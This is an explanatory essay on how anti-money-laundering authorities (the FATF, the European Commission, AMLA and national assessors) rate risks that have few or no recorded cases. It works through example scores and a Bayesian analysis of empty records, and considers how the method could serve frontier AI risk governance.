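# Anti-money-laundering risk ratings as a model for assessing AI risks that have not yet materialized

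## How money laundering risk is rated and why AI assessors might borrow the method

Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from so that its owners can spend it safely. A drug trafficker might pay cash into a restaurant's till, pass the takings through companies in several countries, and end up owning an apartment with no visible link to drugs. Anti-money laundering (AML) covers the laws, supervision and company checks meant to stop this. Here, it also includes measures against the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction (proliferation financing).

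Launderers hide what they do, so AML authorities often have to judge a risk from a handful of cases, or from none. They judge it anyway because the rating helps determine which banks, lawyers or casinos must take extra precautions. Companies that build the most advanced AI models, and the governments that regulate them, must similarly choose precautions against some harms that nobody has yet observed. They can draw on decades of written AML practice in making such judgments, and on a record of where it went wrong.

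### The FATF and the risk-based approach

The Group of Seven set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. This intergovernmental body sets AML standards in 40 recommendations and evaluates countries against them. Its network includes more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2025). Recommendation 1, which dates from 2012, requires countries to identify, assess and understand the money laundering risks they face, and then match their measures to those risks. In October 2020 the FATF extended the recommendation to proliferation financing.

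Recommendation 1 follows a risk-based approach, with stronger measures where risk is higher and simpler ones where it is lower. FATF (2025) now calls such measures "proportionate", meaning they match the level of risk and effectively reduce it. Ratings therefore have practical effects. After its own assessment, France restricted cash and prepaid cards and extended AML duties to some sectors outside the FATF's standards. French notaries must now work with a public deposit office when handling funds.

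Many countries do this work in a national risk assessment, a government's study of how money laundering threatens the country and which sectors are most exposed. According to the FATF's *Money Laundering National Risk Assessment Toolkit*, the standards do not strictly require such a study, but they do require the understanding it should produce. The FATF's *Money Laundering National Risk Assessment Guidance* (2024), which is non-binding and had contributions from more than 90 countries, sets out the method. The FATF's *Revision of ML NRA Guidance* (2025) introduced the new wording on proportionality but did not change the definitions or the main steps.

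### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The FATF divides risk into three components. A *threat* is a person or group that may cause harm, which here means criminals and their helpers who want to hide the origin of funds. It covers their "past, present and future" activity. Assessors judge threats by intent and capability, which means studying a group's expertise, resources and contacts. A *vulnerability* is a feature of a product, sector or control system that a threat can exploit, such as a money-transfer service that handles a lot of cash, or a supervisor with too few staff. A *consequence* is the harm that follows when a threat exploits a vulnerability, whether to the financial system, particular communities or a country's reputation.

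*Inherent risk* is the risk before accounting for safeguards, and *residual risk* is what remains after. The FATF lets countries either treat weak AML controls as a vulnerability or assess controls separately. A country that treats weak controls as a vulnerability and then deducts its controls again when calculating residual risk counts them twice.

### From the first scan to the final rating

An assessment starts with an environmental scan. The team first makes a rough guess, which it will test at the end, about whether its country faces higher or lower risk than others. The guess draws partly on data and partly on the members' professional intuition. The team then lists threats and vulnerabilities with help from police, supervisors, companies, academics and financial intelligence units, the government offices that receive the suspicious activity reports banks and other firms must send when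 they suspect crime. Any topic can go on the list, including a danger with no recorded cases, and being listed does not imply a high rating.

Assessors next rate the threats, which are the crimes that generate money to be laundered and the people who commit them. They rely mostly on counts of past events, such as offences, investigations, suspicious activity reports, convictions and seizures. The FATF warns that such figures mislead, since "there are always undetected crimes" and victims report robbery far more often than human trafficking. Theft will account for the most cases in most countries, but it isn't necessarily the main source of laundered money. Brazil began its 2020 assessment with 62 known laundering methods and, to go beyond its own records, invited institutions to add others that were possible and recurring but had not been formally identified.

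Assessors then score each threat. The FATF suggests a scale of 1 to 10, with a written descriptor for every score, and advises assessors to record why they chose the number. The descriptor should say how likely the threat is to feed laundering, how far it "is involved in ML" (money laundering) in that country, and what harm follows. Assessors can use convictions and seizures to show the extent of a crime that already feeds laundering, but a crime that might feed laundering next year has no such record and can only score at the bottom on extent. Likelihood and consequence could still raise its overall score, but assessors would have to rate both by judgment alone. Italy's method also tends to score threats with a record higher, because one of the three parameters in its estimate of consequences is the number of reports, used as a measure of how often the threat actually occurs.

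Vulnerability ratings follow the same pattern. Assessors examine the country as a whole (its laws, the size of its cash economy, the capacity of its police) and then each sector. High-risk sectors tend to handle a lot of cash, move funds across borders or make it easy to hide who owns what. The FATF prefers supervisors' findings to companies' own accounts as evidence of compliance. Here too the descriptor should refer to how far the weakness "is exploited for ML in the country". The FATF's definition of a vulnerability is broader. It requires only that a threat can exploit the weakness, so it includes weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited.

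A country's vulnerability rating can depend on how assessors combine sector scores. By default, the World Bank's assessment tool averages all sectors, weighted by their importance to the economy. It also offers an alternative that averages only the most vulnerable fifth, on the reasoning that one weak sector can leave the whole country exposed. Suppose a country has ten sectors of equal weight, two with a vulnerability of 9 and eight with a vulnerability of 3. The default gives 4.2 and the alternative gives 9. The default will understate any risk where an attacker needs only one way in.

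Assessors then combine threats and vulnerabilities, often in a matrix or heat map with threat levels along one side and vulnerability levels along the other. A serious threat to an exposed sector rates high. The FATF prescribes no formula and concedes that combining the two often leaves the earlier ratings roughly unchanged. The benefit is that assessors can see which threats exploit which weaknesses. Sweden first rates each sector's threat and vulnerability on a four-grade matrix, and companies act on that rating. It then adds consequence, based on the sector's size and its importance to the financial system and to public trust, to produce a second, systemic rating that lawmakers act on.

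Assessors then estimate how much the existing safeguards (laws, company checks and inspections) reduce the inherent risk. The remainder is the residual risk, which can equal the inherent risk but never exceed it. The FATF advises caution about new measures because a new register of company owners, for example, may have little effect for several years. Finally, the team compares its results with the guess it made at the start. If it guessed that the country was low-risk but then gave high scores to many of the threats, it has to find out which view is wrong.

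### The horizon scan

The last step is a horizon scan, in which assessors review how known risks are changing and which new ones are emerging. The FATF accepts that emerging risks "may not yet be critical enough" for the scored part of the assessment. Countries should still document what they observe and how it affects the present situation, so that assessors can follow up in the next assessment or in a study before then.

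The rule seems sensible, because scores for speculative dangers would draw attention away from known ones, and a written note takes little effort. But it keeps new risks out of the part of the assessment where ratings lead to duties. In its passage on horizon scanning, the FATF doesn't say how to tell when a risk has become "critical enough" to move into that part, or who must decide. It says only that countries should keep testing their expectations about risks that seem likely to reach a critical level.

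Countries have some freedom in how they apply the rule, as two of the FATF's examples show. Australia gave every crime type and sector in its 2024 assessment a three-year outlook (increasing, emerging, stable or decreasing) and expected scams to grow as criminals made more use of AI. Denmark went further in 2018 and rated hacking and espionage as high risk in a section on future crime trends, although the attacks it had experienced until then involved only identity theft or blackmail. Its assessors drew on data from the IMF, Europol and the national statistics office and concluded that more sophisticated technology could put lives in danger. The guidance allows a country to give a high rating to forms of attack it has not yet experienced, but does not call for it. The European Union has since given numerical scores to products with few known cases.

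### Three meanings of "no observed incidents"

A report of no incidents can mean that the harm has never happened anywhere, that it has happened elsewhere but not here, or that it has happened here and nobody noticed. Assessors need different evidence for each of these possibilities.

If the harm has happened elsewhere, the assessor can study the foreign cases and ask whether local conditions differ in relevant ways. The FATF encourages this when it tells countries to consult one another's assessments and keep track of laundering methods reported abroad. If a technique is common in a neighboring country, a small financial center with no recorded cases of it still has reason to worry, and it can learn from its neighbor's cases.

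Undetected harm requires a different approach because the detection methods are at fault. The FATF recommends looking for indirect signs. If a foreign police force makes many requests for information about one type of crime, the country receiving them may have a problem that its own authorities have missed. A country can also compare its trade records with those of its trading partners and look for gaps. The FATF tells assessors to doubt any claim that a sector does "not exist" in their country, since a company abroad may be serving local customers online.

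When a harm has never happened anywhere, assessors have no foreign cases or hidden traces to study. They have to reason from what potential attackers want and can do, and from what the technology makes possible, with support from experiments and expert opinion. AML assessors seldom have to work this way, because they mostly deal with old crimes in new forms, which somebody somewhere has usually tried. Frontier AI sometimes does pose this harder problem. For example, there is no known case in any country of mass deaths from a biological weapon that an AI model helped an amateur to build. Other AI risks are more like those in AML. Criminals may already be misusing a model without its developer noticing, or one developer may have caught a kind of misuse that another has yet to see.

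An empty record looks the same in all three situations. An assessor who mistakes an undetected harm for one that has never occurred will rate the risk too low and fail to fix the detection system that missed it.

### Frontier AI and safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though some researchers reserve the term for models that could threaten public safety. Several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks, which are policies that match model capabilities to required safeguards. Their thresholds can apply before any harm has occurred. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, criticized these policies for developing "in a vacuum" because engineers begin with the technology and do not write out full risk scenarios.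 Developers may underestimate a risk if they ignore what a malicious person stands to gain, or overestimate it if they ignore the obstacles that society puts in the way.

The commentary recommended borrowing from cybersecurity, finance, environmental assessment and general corporate risk management. It did not mention AML, which is a little surprising, because money laundering shares several of the features that the commentary lists as typical of AI risk, including an adversary and harm that falls in large part on society. The fit is poor on speed, because the commentary describes new models arriving every few months and upsetting earlier risk calculations, whereas Australia's assessors work with a three-year outlook.

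### What others have proposed to borrow

Other work on AI policy has also drawn on AML, mostly on its institutions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they regulate AI. The FATF is one of its three main models, along with the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. The paper borrows the FATF's practice of checking whether authorities carry out the rules on their books, which the FATF does by measuring 11 "immediate outcomes". It also cites the FATF's public black and grey lists of countries with weak controls. Under the proposal, participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also withhold specialized chips.

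The paper identifies a difficulty in the analogy. The major powers broadly agree on aviation safety and share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests diverge on AI, and some governments might use an inspection body to learn about their rivals' technology.

A second proposal borrows the bank's duty to know its customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends that the US government place a similar duty on companies that rent out computing power for training AI. Above a set amount of computation, the provider would verify who the customer is and who ultimately owns it, keep records, and report anyone who matches a "high-risk" profile. Most of the suggested warning signs concern the customer's identity, such as unclear funding or ties to a country of concern, but one is a request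 for far more computing power than today's most advanced models need. Using that sign requires no earlier incident, only the view that an unprecedented model may carry unprecedented risks.

Egan and Heim also drew warnings from banking. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers learned to split transactions to stay under the reporting limit, and AI developers could similarly split a large training project. The scheme would also miss specialized models that need little computation but raise concerns about chemical or biological weapons.

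*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) moves the comparison from training models to their everyday use. It rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting what models do once customers have access to them, then looks for lessons in three established systems: financial transaction monitoring under the FATF's standards, the tracking of drug side effects, and aviation incident reporting. Ansari finds the financial system closest in structure because it also monitors very large numbers of small events through regulated intermediaries. The paper concludes that identity checks on that scale are feasible if it is clear who the intermediaries are, and that authorities should adjust reporting thresholds over time rather than fix them in statute. It also concludes that evasion across borders can be contained only with international machinery like the FATF's.

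Ansari acknowledges, however, that none of the three systems matches AI exactly. When someone runs a model on private hardware, there is no intermediary equivalent to the bank. Monitoring individual queries also raises privacy problems closer to those of communications surveillance than to those of financial reporting.

These proposals borrow AML's institutions and monitoring but not its method for deciding how serious a risk is, even though each of them depends on such a decision. Trager and colleagues leave the content of the standards to future agreement among states, Egan and Heim leave the high-risk profiles to the government, and Ansari leaves the reporting thresholds open. A rating method could supply those answers if one designed around past crimes also works for harms that have not yet occurred.

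## The European Union's scores for products with few known cases

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, rates how exposed dozens of products and sectors are to money laundering and terrorist financing, including some with few or no recorded cases of abuse. Its supranational risk assessment covers risks to the EU's internal market and complements the member states' national assessments. The Commission published editions in 2017, 2019 and 2022, and its *Supranational risk assessment report* page listed no later edition in mid-2026. Each edition recommends measures to the member states, and a state that decides not to follow a recommendation must tell the Commission why. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2022) contains the analysis behind the latest edition and covers both known and emerging risks, "whether the risk materialised or not".

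### How the Commission combines threat and vulnerability

For each product, assessors describe how criminals could use it, then score threat and vulnerability from 1 ("lowly significant") to 4 ("very significant"), separately for money laundering and terrorist financing. National experts, Europol and the EU's financial supervisors contribute estimates. The participants reconcile their differences through a procedure borrowed from aviation security, and the Commission makes the final decision.

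The threat score reflects intent and capability. Assessors judge intent from known cases, including foiled attempts, and from how attractive the method seems to criminals. Capability depends on how much expertise, access and money the method takes. A product with no recorded cases can therefore score above 1 on threat if abusing it looks cheap and easy.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2017) assesses vulnerability using three criteria, all of which assessors can judge without any past cases. The first is exposure, which covers the product's features, its customers and the countries involved. The second is awareness, meaning whether the sector and its supervisors understand that criminals may misuse the product, judged partly by how many suspicious activity reports the sector files. The third is the legal framework and controls.

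The 2022 edition kept the weights from the earlier ones, 40% for threat and 60% for vulnerability:

Risk = 0.4 × threat + 0.6 × vulnerability

A result of up to 1.5 is low, 1.6 to 2.5 is medium, 2.6 to 3.5 is high, and 3.6 or more is very high. The Commission calls the result residual risk because the vulnerability score already accounts for safeguards.

With these weights, a product with the lowest threat score and the highest vulnerability score gets 2.8, which is high, while the reverse combination gets 2.2, which is medium. The Commission's formula can therefore give a product a high rating based on its vulnerability alone, whereas the FATF's suggested descriptors tend to keep the scores of new risks low. This makes the formula a better starting point for assessing AI harms that have never occurred.

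The Commission offers no data to support weighting threat at 40% and vulnerability at 60%. It gives vulnerability more weight because it assumes that a weakly protected sector attracts criminals. But the threat score already includes how attractive a method is to criminals, given the safeguards they would face. Weak safeguards therefore raise both scores, and the weighting favors vulnerability, the score they affect most directly.

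The formula also leaves out consequence. The Commission considers the harm from laundering and terrorist financing too difficult to measure and treats it as equally serious for every product. This spares assessors some guesswork, but a channel for small donations and one for millions of euros can receive the same score.

### Football, crowdfunding and free zones

The European Commission knows of no case in which terrorists moved money through professional football. It still rated the threat 2, noting only that terrorist groups do not use the method frequently. It names no group with the intent or the means and does not explain why it chose 2 rather than 1.

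The evidence for the vulnerability score is more specific. Clubs receive part of their funding in cash, which makes it hard to trace where money came from or where it went abroad. Awareness of the risk is growing, but authorities have limited ability to guide the sector. EU anti-money-laundering law did not cover football at the time, and national rules varied. The Commission put vulnerability between 2 and 3, which enters the formula as 2.5:

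(0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 2.5) = 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3, or medium

A threat score of 1 would have given 1.9, which is also medium, so the unexplained choice did not affect the rating. The vulnerability score mattered more, since settling on 3 would have given 2.6, which is high.

Documented cases added only 0.4 points to football's money laundering score, but that was enough to move it from medium to high. In 2016 Portuguese police, supported by Europol, broke up a group of mainly Russian citizens that gave money to struggling clubs, bought them and used them to launder money through player transfers and betting. Citing this and other cases, the Commission set the laundering threat at 3. Vulnerability stayed at 2.5, giving a total of 2.7. Among other measures, the Commission asked member states to consider how players' agents should report suspicious transactions.

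Crowdfunding is a less clear-cut example. The Commission found "little evidence" that criminals had used it to launder money and described their intent to do so as vague because the method takes expertise and may be costly. It relied instead on a scenario in which a project's owner and an investor collude to fund a fictitious project. It also noted that projects were fairly easy to launch, platforms often knew little about where money came from, and some platforms fell outside AML rules. Threat and vulnerability both scored 2, for a total of 2.0. Law enforcement agencies generally considered the risk low, but some agencies and financial intelligence units regarded crowdfunding as a widespread way to launder money.

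Crowdfunding for terrorism was better documented. Investigators had found appeals for "widows, martyrs, religious groups" that brought in small donations, typically of $10 to $50. The Commission again scored threat and vulnerability at 2 each, so a risk with confirmed cases got the same score as one with hardly any. Because the score doesn't show how much evidence supports it, an assessor who wanted to preserve that difference would have to record confidence separately.

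Even so, the medium rating accompanied an existing Commission proposal to extend AML rules to crowdfunding platforms that a 2020 EU regulation on the sector did not cover. The gap in the law seems to have mattered more to the Commission than the number of cases. The Commission also advised platforms to watch for warning signs, such as collecting money before anyone has decided which project it will fund.

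The Commission drew mostly on foreign cases to assess free zones, where traders can store or process goods without paying the usual duties. These zones include the free ports where collectors keep art and other valuables. Operators keep their clients' affairs confidential, and the Commission acknowledged that it lacked information about activity in the EU's own zones. It cited looted antiquities and a diamond fraud in Geneva, stolen money moved through a Philippine economic zone, and drug trading in zones in Laos and Myanmar. It also cited an OECD study that found that one additional free zone in an economy was associated with a 5.9% rise in the value of its counterfeit exports.

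The Commission scored the laundering threat at 3 and vulnerability at 4, giving 3.6, or very high. It scored both at 3 for terrorist financing, although its threat passage described only one case, the antiquities from Syria, Libya and Yemen that Swiss authorities seized in Geneva in 2016. The Commission noted that the EU regulates free zones more strictly than other places do, which weakens the foreign cases as evidence. It based the score for vulnerability to laundering on its terrorist financing analysis, without a separate assessment, and cited the many crimes that police had detected, which are better evidence of threat. With a vulnerability score of 3, the laundering rating would have been high rather than very high.

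The Commission recommended regular independent audits of free zone operators, more sharing of information about who owns the stored goods, and a time limit on storage.

| Product and risk | Evidence of abuse | Threat | Vulnerability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, terrorist financing | No known cases | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 (medium) |
| Football, money laundering | Several police cases | 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 (high) |
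| Crowdfunding, terrorist financing | Some cases, small sums | 2 | 2 | 2.0 (medium) |
| Crowdfunding, money laundering | Little evidence | 2 | 2 | 2.0 (medium) |
| Free zones, terrorist financing | One case described, in Switzerland | 3 | 3 | 3.0 (high) |
| Free zones, money laundering | Many cases, mostly outside the EU | 3 | 4 | 3.6 (very high) |

### The auditors' criticism and the Commission's reply

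In June 2021 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, criticized the risk assessment as part of a wider review of AML work in banking. Its *Special Report* described fragmented institutions and poor coordination at EU level. The auditors found that the risk assessment lacked a geographical focus and did not prioritize risks effectively. They asked the Commission to rank sectors by risk at every stage, explain when and why its priorities changed, and update its analysis of fast-moving sectors.

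The European Commission replied in the 2022 edition that it had begun to act on the recommendation and added a geographical dimension "where relevant and possible". It did not explain there how it would set priorities. It also described its 2021 legislative proposal, which would let it update parts of the assessment more often but lengthen the regular cycle from two years to four.

The 2022 scores suggest that the ratings would still give a supervisor with limited staff little help in deciding where to look first. Of the 42 products with a main score for money laundering, 31 were rated high or very high, 14 of them very high. The fixed consequence score contributes to the problem because it removes one way of telling serious risks from lesser ones.

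The published table also contains results that the formula cannot produce. Trusts score 4.20 for money laundering, above the maximum of 4, and institutional investment scores 0.80 for terrorist financing, below the minimum of 1. Online gambling's terrorist financing score rose from 0.00 in 2019 to 4.00 in 2022, after the Commission reanalyzed several gambling sectors. Zero is also outside the scale and apparently marks products for which the Commission saw no relevant risk. The increase implies that either the risk or the Commission's understanding of it changed a great deal in three years, so a score of zero was not a reliable reason to stop monitoring a product.

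### AMLA's scores for individual firms

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has designed a newer method that relies less on expert judgment and scores individual banks and other financial firms rather than whole sectors. National supervisors currently use different methods, so their results are not comparable. AMLA's *Draft RTS on the assessment of the inherent and residual risk profile* sets out the common method. Regulatory technical standards (RTS) are detailed EU rules.

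Supervisors first collect data on a firm's customers, products and services, distribution channels and countries of operation. Most firms will have to supply no more than 100 to 150 data points, such as the number of customers who hold prominent public positions or the value of prepaid cards issued in the previous year. The method does not use firms' own opinions of their risk.

The method uses fixed thresholds to convert the data into indicator scores from 1 to 4, then takes weighted averages of these to score each of the four categories. It then averages the category scores into an inherent risk score, giving more weight to the worst-scoring categories so that a firm's safe business doesn't fully hide its dangerous business. The same problem arises when countries average their sectors. A score below 1.75 is low, from 1.75 medium, from 2.5 substantial and from 3.25 high.

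Supervisors can adjust the automatic score because of national conditions or something they have learned in their work, but only by one level, and they must record their justification. If they increase a score, they must set it at the bottom of the new level, so they can raise a firm at 2.3 only to 2.5.

The firm's controls receive a score on the same scale, where 4 is the worst. The data used for this score include the number of compliance staff, the share of employees with recent training and the time taken to examine an alert. AMLA does not think automatic scores alone can measure the quality of controls, so supervisors can correct them using inspections or external audits. AMLA's explanatory text suggests that the one-level limit applies here too, but the draft article on controls does not include it.

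If the controls score is higher (worse) than the inherent risk score, the residual risk score equals the inherent risk score. Otherwise, it is the average of the two. A firm with an inherent score of 3.4 and a controls score of 1.6 has a residual score of 2.5, which counts as substantial. A firm with the maximum inherent score of 4 cannot get below 2.5, even with perfect controls.

The method was not yet in force in late 2026. AMLA published its final report in March, according to A&L Goodbody's *AML reform progresses with final RTS on risk assessments* (2026). In early September, AMLA's *Regulatory instruments* page still listed the rules as a draft, and a parallel version for non-financial firms was out for consultation. The rules for financial firms are due to apply from 31 December 2027, once the Commission has adopted them.

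AMLA also ran a trial in the spring, with data due by 22 April. Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA's data collection exercise to test risk assessment models* (2026) reported that the trial was meant to test and calibrate the models and that no firm would receive a score. In 2027 AMLA will use the models to help choose up to 40 firms to supervise directly from 2028. Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA publishes its final report on draft ITS on cooperation* (2026) explained that only firms with a high risk profile that operate in at least six member states are candidates.

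### What AMLA can do about a new product

AMLA's method needs very little evidence of crime. Most of its inherent risk data measure how much customers use a product, and only a few items, such as the number of customers a financial intelligence unit has asked about, point to possible wrongdoing. The method includes four data points specific to crowdfunding, such as the number of donors from high-risk countries, even though the Commission has little evidence that crowdfunding is used for laundering.

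The method does need a record of use, which a new product lacks. Supervisors score a firm only if it began operating by the previous year. Most product data cover the previous year's activity, so a service launched in January would add little or nothing to that year's score, however dangerous it was. If the service fits none of the listed products, it might appear in the data only indirectly, for example through changes in the firm's customers or the countries it deals with. A frontier AI model has no record of use before release either, but its developer can test it first.

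The AMLA draft offers some remedies. When a firm significantly changes its business model in a way that may affect its risk, the supervisor must review its score within four months of learning of the change. The review uses the same indicators, though, so the supervisor may have to rely on the manual adjustment. If a firm with an inherent score of 1.9 launches a product that its supervisor considers extremely risky, the supervisor can raise the score to 2.5, the bottom of the substantial level, but cannot rate the firm high until the data support it.

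AMLA can also change thresholds and weights in each review cycle without new legislation, but the list of data points is in an annex to the regulation, so adding one for an unfamiliar product would presumably take a formal amendment. The Commission's supranational assessment could give earlier warning, because the Commission can score a product that nobody has yet abused, and the draft calls for using the assessment to decide how to adjust the method for each sector. But if the Commission updates it only every four years, a product could come into wide use before anyone scores it.

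## Countries with no recorded terrorist or proliferation financing

Some countries and territories have never prosecuted anyone for financing terrorism. The FATF still requires them to rate the risk, and it now requires the same for proliferation financing. With few or no cases to count, they have to judge how exposed they are and whether their authorities would notice abuse. The European Commission also had few or no cases to count when it scored the money-laundering risk in football.

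### The FATF's rule on absent cases

The FATF's *Terrorist Financing Risk Assessment Guidance* (2019) tells countries to assess their terrorist financing (TF) risk "regardless of the absence of known threats". It says that having no known or suspected cases "does not necessarily mean that a jurisdiction has a low TF risk".

A country with no recorded terrorist financing may still be at risk, because terrorists who never attack it can raise funds there, from willing or deceived donors, or move funds through it. Terrorist financing is also hard to detect, so a country may have no recorded cases only because nobody noticed them. The sums are often small and may come from lawful sources, and preparing an attack can involve nothing more unusual than renting a car or buying a kitchen knife. Terrorist financiers have also used prepaid cards with low limits, which pose little risk of money laundering.

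The FATF issued its *Guidance on Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment and Mitigation* in June 2021 to help countries and firms meet the newer duty to assess and mitigate proliferation financing risk. The duty concerns targeted financial sanctions, which freeze the assets of listed people and organizations and bar others from funding them. HM Treasury's *National risk assessment of proliferation financing* (2021), the UK's first, describes the duty as covering "potential breaches, non-implementation or evasion" of these sanctions. A country therefore cannot meet the duty by reporting that it has found no actual breaches.

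The FATF suggests that countries presume the consequences of terrorist financing are severe, then ask whether anything changes that conclusion. It warns against judging harm by the amount of money alone, since an attack can cost little. Ratings then differ mainly by likelihood, as they do with the Commission's fixed consequence score, and likelihood is the hardest part for a country without cases to estimate.

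### Evidence that can stand in for cases

The FATF suggests that countries with no recorded cases build scenarios from financing methods seen elsewhere, assess how credible each is locally, and interview operational experts at home and in the region. It also names several kinds of data that a country can collect even if it has had no recorded cases.

In a country close to a conflict or an active terrorist group, assessors should examine border controls, smuggling networks and whether customs officers can recognize smuggling linked to terrorism. A distant country's financial and trade links to such areas can matter as much as proximity. Assessors in a financial center can measure transfers to and from conflict zones, local banks' dealings with banks in those zones, and the cash their customers withdraw there.

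Assessors can gauge diaspora ties from World Bank estimates of migration and remittances, and from information on charities that collect for regions with an active terrorist threat. They can also count foreign authorities' requests for extradition, legal assistance or informal help, and study comparable countries. When Sweden examined how its residents had paid for travel to join armed groups in Syria and Iraq, it also reviewed Danish cases for patterns that might appear in Sweden.

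Most of these data measure exposure rather than abuse. A large diaspora that sends money to a region with an active terrorist group gives assessors more payments to consider, but those payments may be ordinary family support.

Papua New Guinea's assessors judged the likelihood of terrorist financing low in 2017 because the country had no domestic terrorism and no communities that might support it. But the country lies between others at high risk, so money could pass through it, and the assessors recognized that even a small sum could contribute to a catastrophe. They concluded the country still needed a strategy.

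Vanuatu also found no evidence of terrorist financing in 2017, but noted that financiers could use its offshore companies to conceal and move funds. Its officials then worked through invented cases, applying the law and completing the forms at each step. Such an exercise tests whether officials can handle a case once it reaches them, but not whether a bank would notice the payment.

Argentina had too few domestic cases to estimate likelihood, so it combined a score for how often a method appears locally with one for how prominent the method is worldwide. The global score is meant to keep assessors from underrating methods that local authorities have missed or that are only now emerging. It could also lead them to overrate a method that depends on conditions Argentina lacks. When scoring consequences, Argentina counted only the harm beyond the deaths and injuries common to all terrorism, because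 otherwise every risk would have scored high.

### Gibraltar and Guernsey

Evaluators responded quite differently to two small financial centers that had no prosecutions. MONEYVAL, a Council of Europe committee that evaluates countries against the FATF's standards, visited Gibraltar in April 2019. Gibraltar's authorities rated the territory's terrorist financing risk low to medium. They had opened several investigations between 2014 and 2018, but none led to a prosecution. Their 2018 national assessment, which adapted the European Commission's product analysis to local conditions, found no proof that the risk had materialized.

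The evaluators questioned the evidence for the rating but did not reject it. Finance accounts for about a fifth of Gibraltar's economy and mainly serves non-residents, including clients from high-risk countries. Financial firms handled transactions with conflict zones yet filed few suspicious activity reports about terrorist financing. They relied almost entirely on checking names against sanctions lists, which would miss a financier who was not listed. The authorities had made too little use of the available data on transactions with conflict zones.

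All but one of Gibraltar's terrorist financing investigations started with a suspicious activity report, so the police were unlikely to learn of a payment that firms overlooked. The evaluators doubted that the absence of prosecutions matched Gibraltar's risk, and they rated its investigation and prosecution of terrorist financing moderately effective, the second-lowest of four grades.

MONEYVAL's *Guernsey Fifth Round Mutual Evaluation Report* (Council of Europe, 2024), based on a visit that April, found that the island had never investigated, prosecuted or convicted anyone for terrorist financing. It still gave Guernsey the second-highest grade for investigation and prosecution.

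The authorities had shown the evaluators edited case files. From these and interviews, the evaluators concluded that staff had examined the financial side thoroughly and had the skills to detect and prosecute a case if one arose. Guernsey also did very little business with countries at high risk of terrorism or its financing, and most of that business was low-risk, such as managing money for wealthy clients.

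MONEYVAL still told Guernsey to revisit its assessment, making fuller use of foreign requests, suspicious activity reports and the authorities' own preliminary inquiries, and examining companies, trusts and money in transit more closely. The treatment of money in transit is a serious gap in the assessment, because funds could reach Guernsey from one low-risk country and leave for another before financing terrorism in a third. Figures on direct dealings with high-risk countries might not show this.

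Guernsey received the better grade with fewer investigations. The visits were five years apart, so the grades are not a controlled comparison, but both times the evaluators looked at what the authorities had examined and what they could have noticed.

### The UK's assessment of proliferation financing

In its 2021 assessment, HM Treasury described seven cases of proliferation financing in the UK. That is too few for useful statistics, so the Treasury based much of the assessment on features of the British economy.

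HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, gathered evidence from government departments, banks, insurers, academics and non-governmental organizations. Its definition included indirect financing, such as payments through networks of front companies, because a narrower one would have left out money that reaches a weapons program in several steps.

It concluded that proliferators were most likely to exploit the UK as a provider of financial and corporate services, including for trade in goods that never enter the country. They were less likely to use it to raise revenue or buy sensitive goods.

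HM Treasury could, for example, identify a weakness in London's insurance market from the way the market is structured. A ship's original insurer may be in Asia and have weak sanctions checks, while the London firm that reinsures the ship knows little about how those checks were done. HM Treasury also considered North Korea's embassy in London a possible source of risk, because North Korean diplomats in other countries had raised money for the regime. It expected strong controls to reduce that risk.

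A count of breaches can mislead because it leaves out events that reveal routes proliferators could use. In one of the seven cases, a UK underwriter had reinsured a ship through a foreign subsidiary. The UN later put the ship and its owner on a sanctions list over reported petroleum transfers with a North Korean-flagged vessel. The underwriter canceled the policy, and the UK's sanctions office found no breach because the ship had not been listed when the underwriter arranged the cover. In another case, a bank froze a payment to an Egyptian shipping company after discovering the company's links to a listed North Korean entity, and the sanctions office found no harm.

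FATF evaluators rated the UK highly effective on proliferation financing in 2018, but HM Treasury did not treat the rating as evidence of low exposure. It described the UK financial system as "particularly susceptible" because of its size and openness. For a later update, it used its *FATF Mutual Evaluation & Proliferation Financing Survey* to ask firms about the risks they face in practice.

### How much a record of no cases proves

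The effect of an empty record can be calculated if an assessor is willing to estimate two numbers. The first is the probability that abuse occurs, judged from exposure before anyone searches for cases. The second is the chance that the authorities would detect the abuse if it did occur. Call these *p* and *d*. If the authorities find nothing, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives:

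Probability of abuse = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If 100 countries each have a 30% probability of abuse and a 20% chance of detecting any that occurs, about 30 will have abuse and 6 of those will detect it. The other 94 will have clean records, though 24 of them will have undetected abuse. A clean record therefore lowers a country's probability of abuse only from 30% to about 26%. With a 90% chance of detection, 73 countries would have clean records and only 3 of those would have undetected abuse, so a clean record would lower the probability to about 4%.

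The table shows the probability of abuse after a search that finds nothing, for three starting probabilities.

| Chance of detection | Starting at 5% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 26% | 55% |
| 50% | 3% | 18% | 43% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% | 13% |

When detection is poor, the estimated risk depends almost entirely on the starting probability. Papua New Guinea's low rating is reasonable if its exposure is low, but its lack of recorded cases adds little support unless its authorities were likely to detect any that occurred.

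Repeating a search adds evidence only if the new search could catch what the last one missed. If each year's search had an independent 20% chance of detecting any financing present, five years without a finding would reduce the probability that it is present from 30% to about 12%. But if banks check only names on sanctions lists, they will miss an unlisted financier every year, and five years without a finding are no stronger evidence than one.

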